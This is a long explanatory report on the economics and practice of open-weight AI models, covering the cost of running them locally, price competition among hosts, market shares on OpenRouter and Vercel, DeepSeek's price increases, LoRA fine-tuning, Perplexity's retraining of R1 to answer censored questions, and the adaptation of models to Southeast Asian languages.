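The larger model in the table is several times faster because it uses under 5% of its parameters for each token. Such a model has many blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. R1 needs 671 GB of memory at eight bits per parameter but reads only about 37 GB per token, so its maximum speed is 18 times that of a model of the same size that uses every parameter.

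The formula gives only an upper limit. gpt-oss-120b runs at less than a third of its ceiling because the processor does other work besides reading weights. Long conversations slow a model further, since the processor must also read the working memory. Hugging Face reports that speed on recent MacBooks falls by 30 to 50% after about 10,000 tokens. Unpacking compressed numbers also takes time. On a server without a graphics chip, Kurt's four-bit Llama produced 4.65 tokens a second, slightly fewer than the eight-bit version's 5.03, although its file was little more than half the size.

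### One reading of the weights for many users

The processor can use each parameter it reads for many tokens of a prompt at once, because all of those tokens are available from the start. In Kurt's measurements on the original sixteen-bit Llama, the server wrote new text at 2.8 tokens a second but processed a 512-token prompt at 80 tokens a second, 28 times as fast.

A data centre does the same with requests from different customers, a practice called batching. With 64 customers waiting, it can read the weights once and produce one token for each. Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the energy saving on an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip. Handling 64 requests at once instead of one raised the chip's power draw from 255 to 883 watts, but cut the energy per request for an 8-billion-parameter model from 6,449 joules to 548. For gpt-oss-120b, the energy per request fell by a factor of almost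 20.

Someone using a laptop alone rarely has 64 questions to ask at once. Data-centre chips also have a smaller advantage that does not depend on batching. Running the same models one request at a time, the B200 produced 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers per joule as the M4 Max.

Batching helps only up to a point, because every customer's conversation needs its own working memory, and arithmetic becomes the bottleneck once enough requests share each reading of the model's weights. Models with many experts also need larger batches. K3 uses 16 of its 896 main experts for each token. If it chose them evenly, 64 simultaneous tokens would require about two thirds of the experts, and each of those would process fewer than two tokens per reading on average. With 1,024 simultaneous tokens, each would process about 18. K3 is therefore cheapest to run for a company with a large, steady stream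 of customers, which favours big hosts over small ones.

### What a token costs at home

The cost of a locally produced token is the price of the machine divided by the number of tokens it will produce in its lifetime, plus the cost of the electricity used per token. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) lists the RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, at $2,000 with a power draw of 575 watts, and assumes electricity at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. The card reads about 1,790 GB a second from its memory, which limits it to about 96 tokens a second when running the 32-billion-parameter R1 distillation at four bits. A cost estimate could assume that it produces 60 tokens a second and lasts four years.

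- In four years of continuous use, the card produces 7.6 billion tokens. Its price works out at $0.26 per million tokens.
- A million tokens take 4.6 hours and 2.7 kilowatt-hours, which cost $0.40.
- The total is $0.66 per million tokens.

Most people's machines are idle for most of the day. At 5% use, or 72 minutes a day, the same $2,000 is spread over 380 million tokens. The card costs $5.28 per million tokens, and electricity brings the total to $5.68, not counting the rest of the computer or the power it draws when idle. Meta offers Muse Spark 1.2 for $0.20 per million output tokens, which is less than the electricity alone, but customers who take the offer must let Meta train on their data.

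A commenter on Hugging Face described a cluster of sixteen DGX Sparks, small desktop AI computers from Nvidia, as by far the cheapest sensible way to run Kimi K3 locally, at about $100,000. Each Spark reads memory at 273 GB a second and draws up to 240 watts. By AMD's breakdown of the weights, K3 has to read about 140 GB per token: 26 GB of experts and nearly all of the 114 GB outside them. At the sixteen machines' combined memory speed, the cluster could produce at most 31 tokens a second for one user.

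| | 32-billion R1 distillation on an RTX 5090 | Kimi K3 on sixteen DGX Sparks |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price | $2,000 | $100,000 |
| Speed for one user | 60 tokens/s (assumed) | 31 tokens/s (ceiling) |
| Cost per million tokens, full use | $0.66 | $31 |
| Cost per million tokens, 5% use | $5.68 | $516 |

Moonshot's launch price for K3 was $15 per million output tokens. Customers also pay $3 per million input tokens, or $0.30 per million for text that its servers have recently processed. A programmer who sends ten input tokens for every output token, with 90% of the input at the lower rate, pays about $21 in total per million output tokens. One person with a private cluster would pay more than that even if the cluster ran day and night at its theoretical maximum speed. At 5% use, the cost would be about 25 times Moonshot's.

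If eight people shared the cluster and used it continuously, each reading of the weights outside the experts would serve all eight, and the cost would fall to about $8 per million tokens at the theoretical maximum speed. Real speeds would be lower because the machines have to exchange data over a network. A company with constant demand might still match the hosted price, but an individual almost certainly could not.

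Pan and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion for small models. They calculate that a $2,000 card running a 32-billion-parameter model pays for itself in 2.3 months if the alternative is GPT-5. This assumes the card works at full capacity throughout office hours. At 5% of that workload, it would take nearly four years to pay for itself. They also assume a speed of 200 tokens a second, which is plausible only if the card handles several requests at once. At the eight-bit precision they assume, the limit for one user is about 56. They also leave out staff and maintenance costs. The comparison with GPT-5 makes sense for a company that would otherwise buy GPT-5, but a company happy with a small model could rent one for much less.

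Hardware prices have a larger effect on the cost per token when a machine is used less. The $2,000 price of the card dates from 2025, and AI hardware contains a lot of memory, so it costs more when memory prices rise. If the card now cost twice as much, a million tokens would cost $0.93 instead of $0.66 at full use, and $10.96 instead of $5.68 at 5% use. Data centres also pay more for memory, but they spread the increase over many more tokens. A rise in memory prices therefore makes local inference less competitive, except for people who already own a suitable computer.

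### How good local models are

In September 2026, Mozilla used Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index to compare the best models for each class of hardware. With no limit on hardware, the best open-weight model scored three points below the closed leader. The gap was ten points for models that fit on one server and 23 points for those that fit on a single graphics card. Someone with one card therefore gives up far more quality than the usual comparisons of open-weight and closed models suggest.

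Local models have nevertheless improved quickly. Hugging Face's article tracks the best open-weight model that would run on the most expensive MacBook. Between May 2024 and May 2026 the laptop's maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, while the best model's score on the same index rose from 10 to 47. The article credits models with few active parameters, heavier quantization and better training of small models. Qwen3.6 27B, which takes up only 15 GB at four bits, scored 46. These scores are for uncompressed models, and the article estimates that four-bit copies would score one to three points lower. (Artificial Analysis revised its index between May and September, so these scores don't line up exactly with Mozilla's gaps.)

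Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single top gaming card match frontier performance after 6 to 12 months, based on models released up to August 2025. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from July 2025 scored 53 on the Intelligence Index of the time, one point more than OpenAI's o1 had scored less than eight months earlier. But it scored 71% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, below o1's 75%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

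Many everyday questions don't need a frontier model in any case. Saad-Falcon and colleagues collected about a million queries, mainly real ChatGPT prompts and reasoning problems, and ran them on more than twenty models with at most 20 billion active parameters. The best local model of each year answered a growing share of them successfully:

| Year | Best local model | Queries answered successfully |
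|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | 23.2% |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | 71.3% |

Averaged over the study's four sets of questions, Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 80.3% and gpt-oss-120b on 72.0%. The local model did about as well as Gemini on ordinary chat but worse on reasoning. Its weights need 63 GB of memory, more than most laptops have. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 fits on many laptops and answered 57.5% of the queries.

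The study's headline figure is higher, at 88.7%, but it counts a query as answered if any of the local models got it right. To match that figure, a user would have to know in advance which model to ask. Some of the successes on multiple-choice questions may be luck, since twenty independent random guesses at a question with ten options have an 88% chance of including the correct answer. For chat, a local answer succeeded if an AI judge rated it at least as good as one from Qwen3-235B, a larger open-weight model, so the result is weak evidence of how local answers compare with the best closed model's. The main tests covered only single questions, not long tasks.

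Users can combine local and hosted models. In a simulation of 80.2 million queries, software sent easy queries to small models on local machines and the rest to a large model in a data centre. When the software chose correctly 80% of the time, total cost fell by 59% compared with sending everything to the large model. Most of the saving came from using smaller models, so a company might also get much of it by renting small models. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) describes how businesses increasingly match the size of the model to the job.

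### The software that made local inference practical

The most influential program for running downloaded models is still llama.cpp. It works on ordinary processors as well as graphics chips and needs little other software. Its GGUF file format stores the compressed weights with the information needed to load them, so a user can often download one file and start. Volunteers contribute new compression formats and publish converted copies of models, usually without formal tests. Kurt compared the formats because most advice on choosing one was anecdotal.

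Ollama makes this even simpler by downloading a suitable version of a model and starting it with one command. Other programs on the computer can then send it requests much as they would to a paid service. Another tool, llamafile, combines the model and the program that runs it in a single file. *Running an open-source LLM in 2025*, a guide from Mozilla.ai, points out that people can use such tools with almost no technical knowledge, but that ordinary computers are not designed for large models.

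MLX is Apple's set of programming tools for the chips in its computers. In these machines the main processor and the graphics processor share memory, so a Mac can hold much larger models than most gaming cards can. Awni Hannun used MLX to run Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, on two Macs with M3 Ultra chips. InfoQ (2025) reported that the Macs produced 15 tokens a second, or about 11 English words. That is fast enough for reading an answer as it appears, but slow for an agent that has to write tens of thousands of tokens.

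The choice of program has a modest effect on efficiency. On an M4 Max, Saad-Falcon and colleagues found llama.cpp 3 to 12% more efficient than vLLM and SGLang, two programs more common in data centres.

Software has not removed all the difficulties. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge with open models, and 23% named complex deployment, hosting or scaling. 17% said the models were not good enough, so for many organisations running the model is a bigger obstacle than its quality.

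### Privacy, offline use and keeping the model

Local inference keeps private data on the user's own machines, as at the Magdeburg and Erlangen hospitals, but it only prevents exposure through the model itself. Search terms still leave the machine if the user connects the model to a web search tool, and anyone who breaks into the computer can still read what is on it.

A downloaded model also works without an internet connection, which matters on ships, on secure government networks and in places with poor coverage. Mozilla mentions farmers in East Africa who, without a phone signal, photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on their phones.

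The owner of a local copy can also keep a tested version for years, because no supplier can withdraw it. But the owner has to fix faults, install security updates for the surrounding software and replace broken hardware.

New downloads are less independent because most pass through Hugging Face, which hosts more than 3 million models. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, bought the company in September 2026 for nearly $13 billion, as Gillin reports. Nvidia has good reason to keep the site running, since people who download models need chips to run them. An organisation that depends on a model should still keep its own backup of the weights and a working version of the software that runs them.

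## Competing hosts, prices and what customers buy

Most customers who want a large open-weight model rent it from a host, because few of them could keep a suitable server busy. Several hosts can sell the same model, so each risks losing customers to a cheaper one. In 2025, open-weight models cost roughly 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but customers still spent most of their money on closed models. In mid-2026, closed models still accounted for most spending on the one marketplace that publishes spending figures, although open-weight models by then accounted for most of the tokens on OpenRouter.

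### How hosts push the price down

The owner of a closed model decides who may sell it and usually sets the price. Nagle and Yue found that five hosts offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, all at the same price, and that only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5. The open-weight DeepSeek V3 had 16 hosts.

A host pays nothing for weights under a permissive licence, so its main expense is the hardware:

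cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the server ÷ (millions of tokens per hour when full × share of capacity in use)

Suppose a server costs $16 an hour to rent and produces 36 million tokens an hour when full. A million tokens cost the host $0.44, or $1.78 if the server is only a quarter full. If existing hosts of an open-weight model charge $3, a newcomer can charge $2 and make a profit even with a mostly idle server. More hosts enter and undercut one another until only those with busy servers make money, at a price a little above $0.44. A closed model may cost just as little to run, but nobody can undercut its owner with the same model. The owner can charge more as long as customers think the model is worth it, and uses the difference to pay for training.

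*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) combines prices and usage from OpenRouter's website with Microsoft's records of what companies used on its Azure cloud. The number of hosts that had appeared on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, mainly because of newcomers selling open-weight models. The newcomers concentrated on popular models. Fourteen open-weight models had ten or more hosts, while 137 had only one. Even a lone host cannot charge whatever it likes, since a high price would attract a competitor.

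Prices for the same open-weight model nevertheless varied widely. Faster hosts charged more, and some hosts may save money by compressing the model or accepting only shorter inputs. Customers also did little to seek out small savings. Demirer and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of −1.11, meaning a host charging 1% more handled about 1.1% fewer tokens. A host that cuts its price by 10% would gain about 12% more tokens but only about 1% more revenue, so the cut is profitable only if using spare capacity costs almost nothing. The response would be far larger if hosts offered identical products and buyers watched prices closely.

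The estimate is uncertain. Its standard error implies a plausible range of roughly −0.7 to −1.5, and OpenRouter's software sends many requests to cheap hosts without the customer choosing one. The estimate also measures how usage shifts between hosts of the same model, so total demand for AI probably responds less to price. Demirer and colleagues therefore doubt that price cuts raise total spending in the short run, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. It could still happen over several years as companies find new uses for cheap models.

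### The price difference at equal scores

For the comparison with closed models, Demirer and colleagues took 152 models and fitted an equation of the form

log(price) = a + b × score + c × open + other features

Here price is the charge per million input tokens, score is the model's result on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and open is 1 for an open-weight model and 0 for a closed one. In one version, c was −2.00, which means an open-weight model costs e^(−2.00), or 13.5%, of the price of a closed model with the same score and features. If the closed model cost $2.00, the open-weight one would cost $0.27. The discount ranged from 85% to 91%, depending on which other features were included.

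A 2026 version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* repeats the figure of about 90% in its abstract. The abstract omits the elasticity, which the working paper had called preliminary.

The Azure records may explain why so few customers switch despite such a large discount. In mid-2025 about half the companies used a single model in a given month, down from three quarters two years earlier. Most of the others still gave more than 90% of their work to one model. These figures probably overstate loyalty, because Azure sold mainly OpenAI's models then and its customers may have bought others elsewhere. But if most companies depend on one main model, a cheaper alternative matters to them mainly when they next replace it.

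### An estimate of $24.8 billion in forgone savings

Nagle and Yue studied OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models accounted for about 80% of tokens and 96% of revenue. That summer, customers paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open-weight ones.

Customers used OpenAI's closed GPT-4.1 far more than Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 235B, although Qwen scored higher on the science questions of GPQA (75% against 67%) and cost less ($0.18 per million input tokens against $2.00). For each week from June to August, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that an open-weight model beat on both price and a benchmark score, and calculated the saving if every customer had switched. The median saving across four benchmarks and three ways of picking the replacement was 70.6% of all spending on OpenRouter. Applied to an estimated market of $35.1 billion, that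 share gives a saving of $24.8 billion for 2025.

That figure depends on several assumptions:

1. OpenRouter's customers are typical, although it carried just under 1% of the market.
2. The market was worth $35.1 billion. Nagle and Yue extrapolated this from a survey covering the first half of the year. Their other methods gave $42.7 billion and $60.4 billion, and the full range of savings runs from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.
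3. A higher benchmark score means the replacement would do the customer's work at least as well.
4. Hosts could have served all the new customers at the lowest price then on offer.

Nagle and Yue interpret the sum as the value customers place on everything that prices and scores don't capture, rather than as pure waste. They also note that customers could have saved some of the money by switching to newer, cheaper closed models.

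They also did the reverse calculation and found that if open-weight models had disappeared, their users would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year for the cheapest adequate closed models. This benefit is much smaller, but they assumed that closed models would have kept their 2025 prices. If open-weight competition was holding those prices down, users of closed models benefited too, and the calculation doesn't include that benefit.

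### Why customers pay more for closed models

The savings estimate does not explain why customers paid extra. Nagle and Yue list possible reasons, including qualities that benchmarks don't measure, the work of adapting to a new model, and the reassurance of an established supplier that a customer can hold responsible. Some buyers are also misinformed. Nagle and Yue met organisations that expected an open model to expose their data to competitors, or that confused using a Chinese model with using a Chinese host.

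Mozilla's 2026 developer survey gives a partial test, because several of the difficulties that developers reported with open models correspond to these explanations.

| Possible reason for choosing closed models | Related difficulty with open models | Developers naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Security, privacy or compliance | 26% |
| Support | Maintenance and updates | 24% |
| Support | Lack of specialised support | 22% |
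| Switching costs | Integration with existing systems | 18% |
| Poor information | Evaluating or comparing models | 18% |
| Better quality | Performance not good enough | 17% |

Customers complained about trust and support more often than about quality. Infrastructure costs were the most common complaint, but they cannot explain why OpenRouter's customers preferred closed models, because those customers were all renting access to models.

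The survey probably understates the importance of quality. Half the developers used both kinds of model, so they could already give the hardest tasks to closed ones and had little reason to complain about open ones. Overall, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, but these figures count a developer who experiments with a small model the same as one whose company spends millions. Open models were also used in finished products or services 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to a lack of tools rather than a lack of capability.

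Marketplace data make quality look more important. Vercel, a cloud company, runs AI Gateway, a service where customers can change models by editing one line of code. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), Anthropic still took 65% of spending there in July 2026. When Anthropic's Fable 5 came back that month after a three-week suspension, its daily use returned almost exactly to the earlier level. Nine in ten of the teams using it were new to it, so habit cannot explain why they chose one of the most expensive models on sale.

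Adapting to a new model takes more than changing one line of code, because a company also has to rewrite its instructions and repeat its tests. In Demirer and colleagues' data, use of Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost token for token, while use of competing models barely changed. Anthropic's customers may have preferred how its models work, or they may have wanted to avoid the effort of moving to another family. The evidence fits a mix of reasons, with quality mattering most for difficult work and trust and support mattering most to cautious companies.

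### OpenRouter in 2026

Open-weight models had a much larger share of tokens on OpenRouter in 2026 than in 2025. Estimates for 2025 disagree. Nagle and Yue put the share between 15% and 30% from May to September, while a chart by Demirer and colleagues shows it reaching 45% in August and falling back to 25% by December. For June 2026, the investor Tunguz, in *Competition is a discovery procedure*, put it at 69.1% of the tokens that could be assigned to open or closed models.

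Chinese models drove much of OpenRouter's growth. Asplund reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that they went from a small fraction of use in March to more than half by July, as total token use nearly tripled. In August, eight of OpenRouter's ten most-used models had open weights, according to Mozilla, and DeepSeek ended Google's 51-week run as the developer with the most requests. DeepSeek had released its V4 models in April and cut the price of the larger one by 75%. New models were also better suited to agents, which use far more tokens than chatbots do. On Vercel's gateway, a request to Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens as one to the earlier Kimi K2.5.

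This does not show that open-weight models handle most of the world's AI use. If a marketplace handles 1% of all tokens and the open-weight share there rises from 25% to 69%, the share in the whole market rises by only 0.44 percentage points, unless customers elsewhere make the same shift. They may not, because OpenRouter mostly serves young software companies, and programming accounted for nearly half of its tokens in late 2025. Its figures also exclude chatbot subscriptions, contracts directly with OpenAI or Anthropic, and models run on people's own machines.

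A single promotion can also change the rankings. In August 2025, Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model from xAI, gained a large share within a week, partly because a popular coding tool offered it free.

Large companies bought differently. a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter, surveyed technology chiefs for *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*. Of those surveyed, 78% had OpenAI models in production, and OpenAI received about 56% of their spending. By comparison, OpenAI handled 13% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in July 2026.

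### Share of tokens and share of revenue

Token counts are also a poor guide to revenue, because a cheap model can process a huge amount of text and bring in very little money. Vercel publishes both measures.

| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% |
| June | 29% | under 4% |
| July | 36% | 8.6% |

If open-weight models have a share t of tokens and cost k times as much per token as closed ones, their share of revenue is

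tk ÷ (tk + 1 − t)

Vercel's July figures imply that an open-weight token cost about a sixth as much as other tokens (k ≈ 0.17). At the same ratio, open-weight models' 69.1% share of tokens on OpenRouter would bring in about 27% of revenue. This estimate is rough because the two marketplaces have different customers. Vercel also uses list prices, which ignore discounts, and counts a model as open-weight only if it comes from one of four Chinese developers that sell their own models.

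Almost all of July's increase in open-weight revenue came from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. Customers will evidently pay more for an open-weight model that can do difficult work. Hosts also compete less to serve K3 than to serve a small model, because K3 needs a lot of hardware and its licence requires larger hosts to negotiate with Moonshot AI.

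OpenRouter has grown quickly. Asplund estimates its revenue at $140 million a year as of July 2026. If nearly all of that came from its fee of about 5.5%, customers were spending about $2.5 billion a year through it, compared with the $182 million that Nagle and Yue estimated for 2025. Its share of the market may have risen above 1%, depending on how fast sales grew elsewhere.

### Cheap mid-range models and expensive leading ones

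Economic theory offers a reason why closed sellers might lose the cheap end of the market and keep most of the money. A customer prefers a closed model to an open-weight one if the extra quality is worth at least the extra cost:

v × (q_closed − q_open) ≥ p_closed − p_open

The letter q stands for quality, p for price, and v for what one more point of quality is worth to that customer.

Suppose an open-weight model scores 50 and costs $1 per million tokens. A closed company sells a mid-range model that scores 51 and a leading model that scores 60. A translation service values each point at $0.20, so it will pay at most $1.20 for the mid-range model. A software company values each point at $5. If the mid-range model sells for $1.20, the software company will pay up to $1.20 + 9 × $5 = $46.20 for the leading model. The closed company does best by keeping its mid-range price close to that of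 the open-weight model and charging far more for its leading model.

Open-weight models lower the leading model's price only by approaching its quality. If the open-weight model improved to 58 at the same price, the software company would pay no more than 1 + 5 × 2 = $11 for the leading model. A closed company can restore its premium by releasing a better model.

Prices in the summer of 2026 partly fit the theory. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5, while DeepSeek charged $0.28 for V4-Flash. OpenAI competed at the low end with GPT-5-Nano, which averaged a sixth of the typical price per token on Vercel's gateway, or nearly three times as much as V4-Flash. Anthropic did not compete there, and its cheapest model, Haiku 4.5, cost about two thirds of the gateway's average. Anthropic's average price per token rose from 3.4 times that of all other developers in June to 4.4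 times in July, partly because Fable 5 had returned. Tunguz (2025) found a similar division earlier on OpenRouter, where closed sellers kept their pricing power for critical work and open-weight models attracted customers who cared most about cost.

Companies with closed models usually offer lower prices by launching a cheaper model rather than cutting the price of an existing one. Demirer and colleagues found that, weighted by use, prices changed in 0.9% of weeks for closed models and 10.5% for open-weight models.

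Test scores do not predict the premium well, either. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 was two points behind Fable 5 at 30% of the price and three points behind the highest-scoring closed model at 60% of the price, which means the top-scoring model cost about half as much as Fable 5. Closed sellers also do not always match open-weight prices when the scores are close. V4-Flash was one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that no tracked model was both better and cheaper per task, so Luna, which was better, cannot have been cheaper.

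### DeepSeek raises its prices

Open-weight prices can go up as well as down. DeepSeek made its 75% discount on V4-Pro permanent in May 2026, which set off a price war in China. By the end of June, it was planning a surcharge for busy hours (Jiang, 2026, *DeepSeek bucks China’s AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services*). It then announced much larger increases, effective 16 August. Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) lists the new peak rates for V4-Pro.

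| Per million tokens | Old price | New peak price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input the servers have recently processed | 0.025 yuan | 0.3 yuan | 12 times |
| Other input | 3 yuan | 9 yuan | 3 times |
| Output | 6 yuan | 27 yuan | 4.5 times |

The widely reported 1,100% price increase applies only to recently processed input, which had cost almost nothing. A programmer who sends ten input tokens, nine of them recently processed, for every output token would pay 4.2 times as much as before.

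DeepSeek charges peak rates between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. Beijing time, except for a two-hour break starting at noon, and half as much the rest of the time. Someone working office hours in New York would pay only the lower rate, about $1.98 per million output tokens, which is still more than twice the old price of $0.87. Even the peak price of $3.96 was less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Fable 5.

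DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*). The company was also raising money and preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had reason to improve its finances. Computing power was scarce too. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and some Chinese cloud companies had already raised prices by May, and the fast memory used in AI chips had become more than six times as expensive in six months. Competition pushes prices towards the cost of running a model, so prices can rise when that cost does.

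Published weights still limited what DeepSeek could charge. Before the increase, TokenMonopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers*, an anonymous price tracker, listed 15 hosts for V4-Pro. For 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens a month, DeepSeek was cheapest at $91, followed by Baidu at $160, and the most expensive host charged $833. At DeepSeek's new rates, the same usage cost about $317 in peak hours and $158 at other times. Five other hosts had been charging less than $317. If they kept their prices, a customer could switch to one of them and keep using V4-Pro, which customers of a closed model cannot do.

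### How much of the fall in prices comes from open weights

Even with such increases, AI of a given quality costs far less than it did a few years ago, though estimates of the drop vary widely. Demirer and colleagues found that the lowest price for a model as good as GPT-4 fell a thousandfold in two years, or about 32-fold a year. Mozilla reported a 60-fold fall over 45 months, or about threefold a year. The results depend heavily on which models the researchers count as equal to GPT-4 and which prices they use.

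A model's price is the cost of running it multiplied by the seller's markup. Better chips, smaller models and more efficient software reduce the cost, while competition reduces the markup. If the whole 90% price difference between open-weight and closed models is markup that competition among hosts has removed, competition accounts for a tenfold fall in price. Lower running costs would then have to account for the remaining hundredfold fall on Demirer and colleagues' figures, but only a sixfold fall on Mozilla's.

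The contribution of open weights could be smaller than tenfold, because part of the 90% difference may reflect quality that benchmarks miss and because OpenAI, Google and other closed sellers also compete with one another. It could be larger if open-weight models had already forced closed sellers to lower their prices. Competition and efficiency also affect each other, since hosts that compete on price have a strong reason to make their software faster, and developers who publish efficient designs help their competitors cut costs. No study cited here separates these effects, so any exact division would be a guess.

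The average price per token on Vercel's gateway fell by 13.6% in July 2026, mainly because customers moved work to cheaper models, including both DeepSeek's open-weight models and OpenAI's closed GPT-5-Nano. If customers had kept using the same mix of models as in June, the average would hardly have changed.

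## Fine-tuning, derivatives and concentration among open developers

Hosts that rent out the same open-weight model compete mainly on price and speed, but anyone with the weights can also use them to make a different model. By the end of November 2026, developers had published more than 170,000 models made from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to Hugging Face figures reported by 凤凰网. A derivative can cost a few hundred dollars or less to make, but it still needs a base model that someone else paid to train. Since 2023, developers who make derivatives have moved from Mistral's models to Llama and then to Qwen.

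### Changing a large matrix with two thin ones

A language model keeps most of its parameters in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. One matrix in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), working mainly at Microsoft, proposed a cheaper method in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves the original matrix W as it is and learns a correction made from two much thinner matrices, B and A:

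W′ = W + BA

B has as many rows as W but only r columns, while A has r rows and as many columns as W. The number r is the rank, and developers often choose something between 4 and 64. Multiplying B by A gives a grid the same size as W. Suppose W has three rows and three columns, and r is 1. If B is the column (2, −1, 0) and A is the row (1, 0, 3), their product is

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
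| −1 | 0 | −3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Six numbers produce a correction for all nine places in the grid, but every row of the correction is a multiple of the same pattern, (1, 0, 3). A higher rank allows more patterns, and Hu and colleagues found that many tasks need surprisingly few.

For the Llama matrix at rank 16, B and A have 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers each. Together they have 131,072, which is 1/128 as many as the matrix they correct. The table gives the count for the whole model, with a correction for each of the main matrices in every layer.

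| Llama 3.1 8B | Full fine-tuning | LoRA at rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to train in one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | 16,777,216 | 131,072 |
| Numbers to train in the whole model | 8.03 billion | 41.9 million |
| Size of the result at 16 bits | 16 GB | 84 MB |
| Memory for parameters during training | about 128 GB | about 17 GB |

The memory figures assume a common training set-up that needs about 16 bytes for each parameter it changes. Besides the parameter itself, it stores the gradient, which indicates how to change the parameter, and running averages of earlier gradients. LoRA needs this extra memory only for the thin matrices it trains. QLoRA saves more memory by also storing the unchanged weights in four bits each. The hospital in Erlangen used QLoRA to train its letter-writing model.

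LoRA reduces memory use more than computation. Each token still has to pass through the whole model, and the error has to pass back through it, so the work per token falls by only about a third. Adaptation takes far less computation than training from scratch mainly because it uses far less text. Erlangen used two graphics cards for 58 hours, or 116 card-hours. Meta reported using 1.3 million chip-hours, about 11,000 times as many, to train the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and its chips were faster.

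After training, a developer can add BA to W, and the model runs exactly as fast as before. The developer can also keep the thin matrices in a separate file, called an adapter. A company with 100 specialised versions of Llama 3.1 8B would need 1,600 GB to store them as full models, but only about 24 GB to store one base model and 100 adapters.

### Retraining R1 to answer censored questions

As released, R1 often refused to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, or recited the government's position. In January 2025 the testing company Promptfoo asked it 1,360 such questions, and it refused about 85% of them.

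On 18 February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a retrained version of the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1. Perplexity's experts listed about 300 censored topics, and the company built a classifier to recognise questions about them in several languages. It used the classifier to pick out 40,000 prompts from users who had agreed to let it train on their queries. Perplexity wrote that the hardest part was collecting factual answers that also showed sound reasoning. It then trained R1 further on the prompts and answers.

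Perplexity tested R1 1776, its fine-tuned version of R1, on more than 1,000 sensitive questions in several languages. Human annotators and AI judges checked whether each model evaded the question or gave an overly sanitised answer, and R1 1776 did this much less often than R1. For example, when asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price, R1 repeated Beijing's claim to the island, while R1 1776 discussed the risk to Nvidia's chip supply. The two models scored about the same on mathematics and reasoning tests.

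Perplexity wrote both the training set and the test, so an outside check is stronger evidence. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025), Rager, Wendler and colleagues examined the smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The unquantized model resisted censorship as Perplexity had intended, but a quantized copy went back to refusing some questions in line with Chinese government policy, possibly because the retraining had changed some parameters by less than the rounding in quantization did. People who download a compressed copy of an adapted model should therefore repeat the tests that matter to them.

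To make R1 1776, Perplexity needed R1's weights, a licence that allowed changes, and servers large enough to train a model of that size. A customer of DeepSeek's own service could not have made it.

### Adding a language

NTIA had expected open weights to help language communities too small to interest a large company. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has worked on this since 2023 with SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages such as Thai, Tamil and Burmese. It trained the first versions from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on nearly a trillion tokens. In 2024 it began building on other developers' models instead, first Llama and Google's Gemma and then, in November 2025, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3.

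AI Singapore trained the Qwen-based version on more than 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. That is far more than a hospital would use, but only about 0.3% of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3. On AI Singapore's own test of the region's languages, the model ranked first among open-weight models with fewer than 200 billion parameters. A small national team could not have paid to develop the general abilities the model got from Qwen.

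Text in a small language is often harder to get than a base model. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, which has little commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them.

### What adaptation seldom adds

R1 1776 was no better than R1 at mathematics, which Perplexity had not tried to improve. Fine-tuning works well for changing which of its existing abilities a model uses, and in what style. It rarely gives a model broad new abilities, as Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 when they tested models that imitated ChatGPT.

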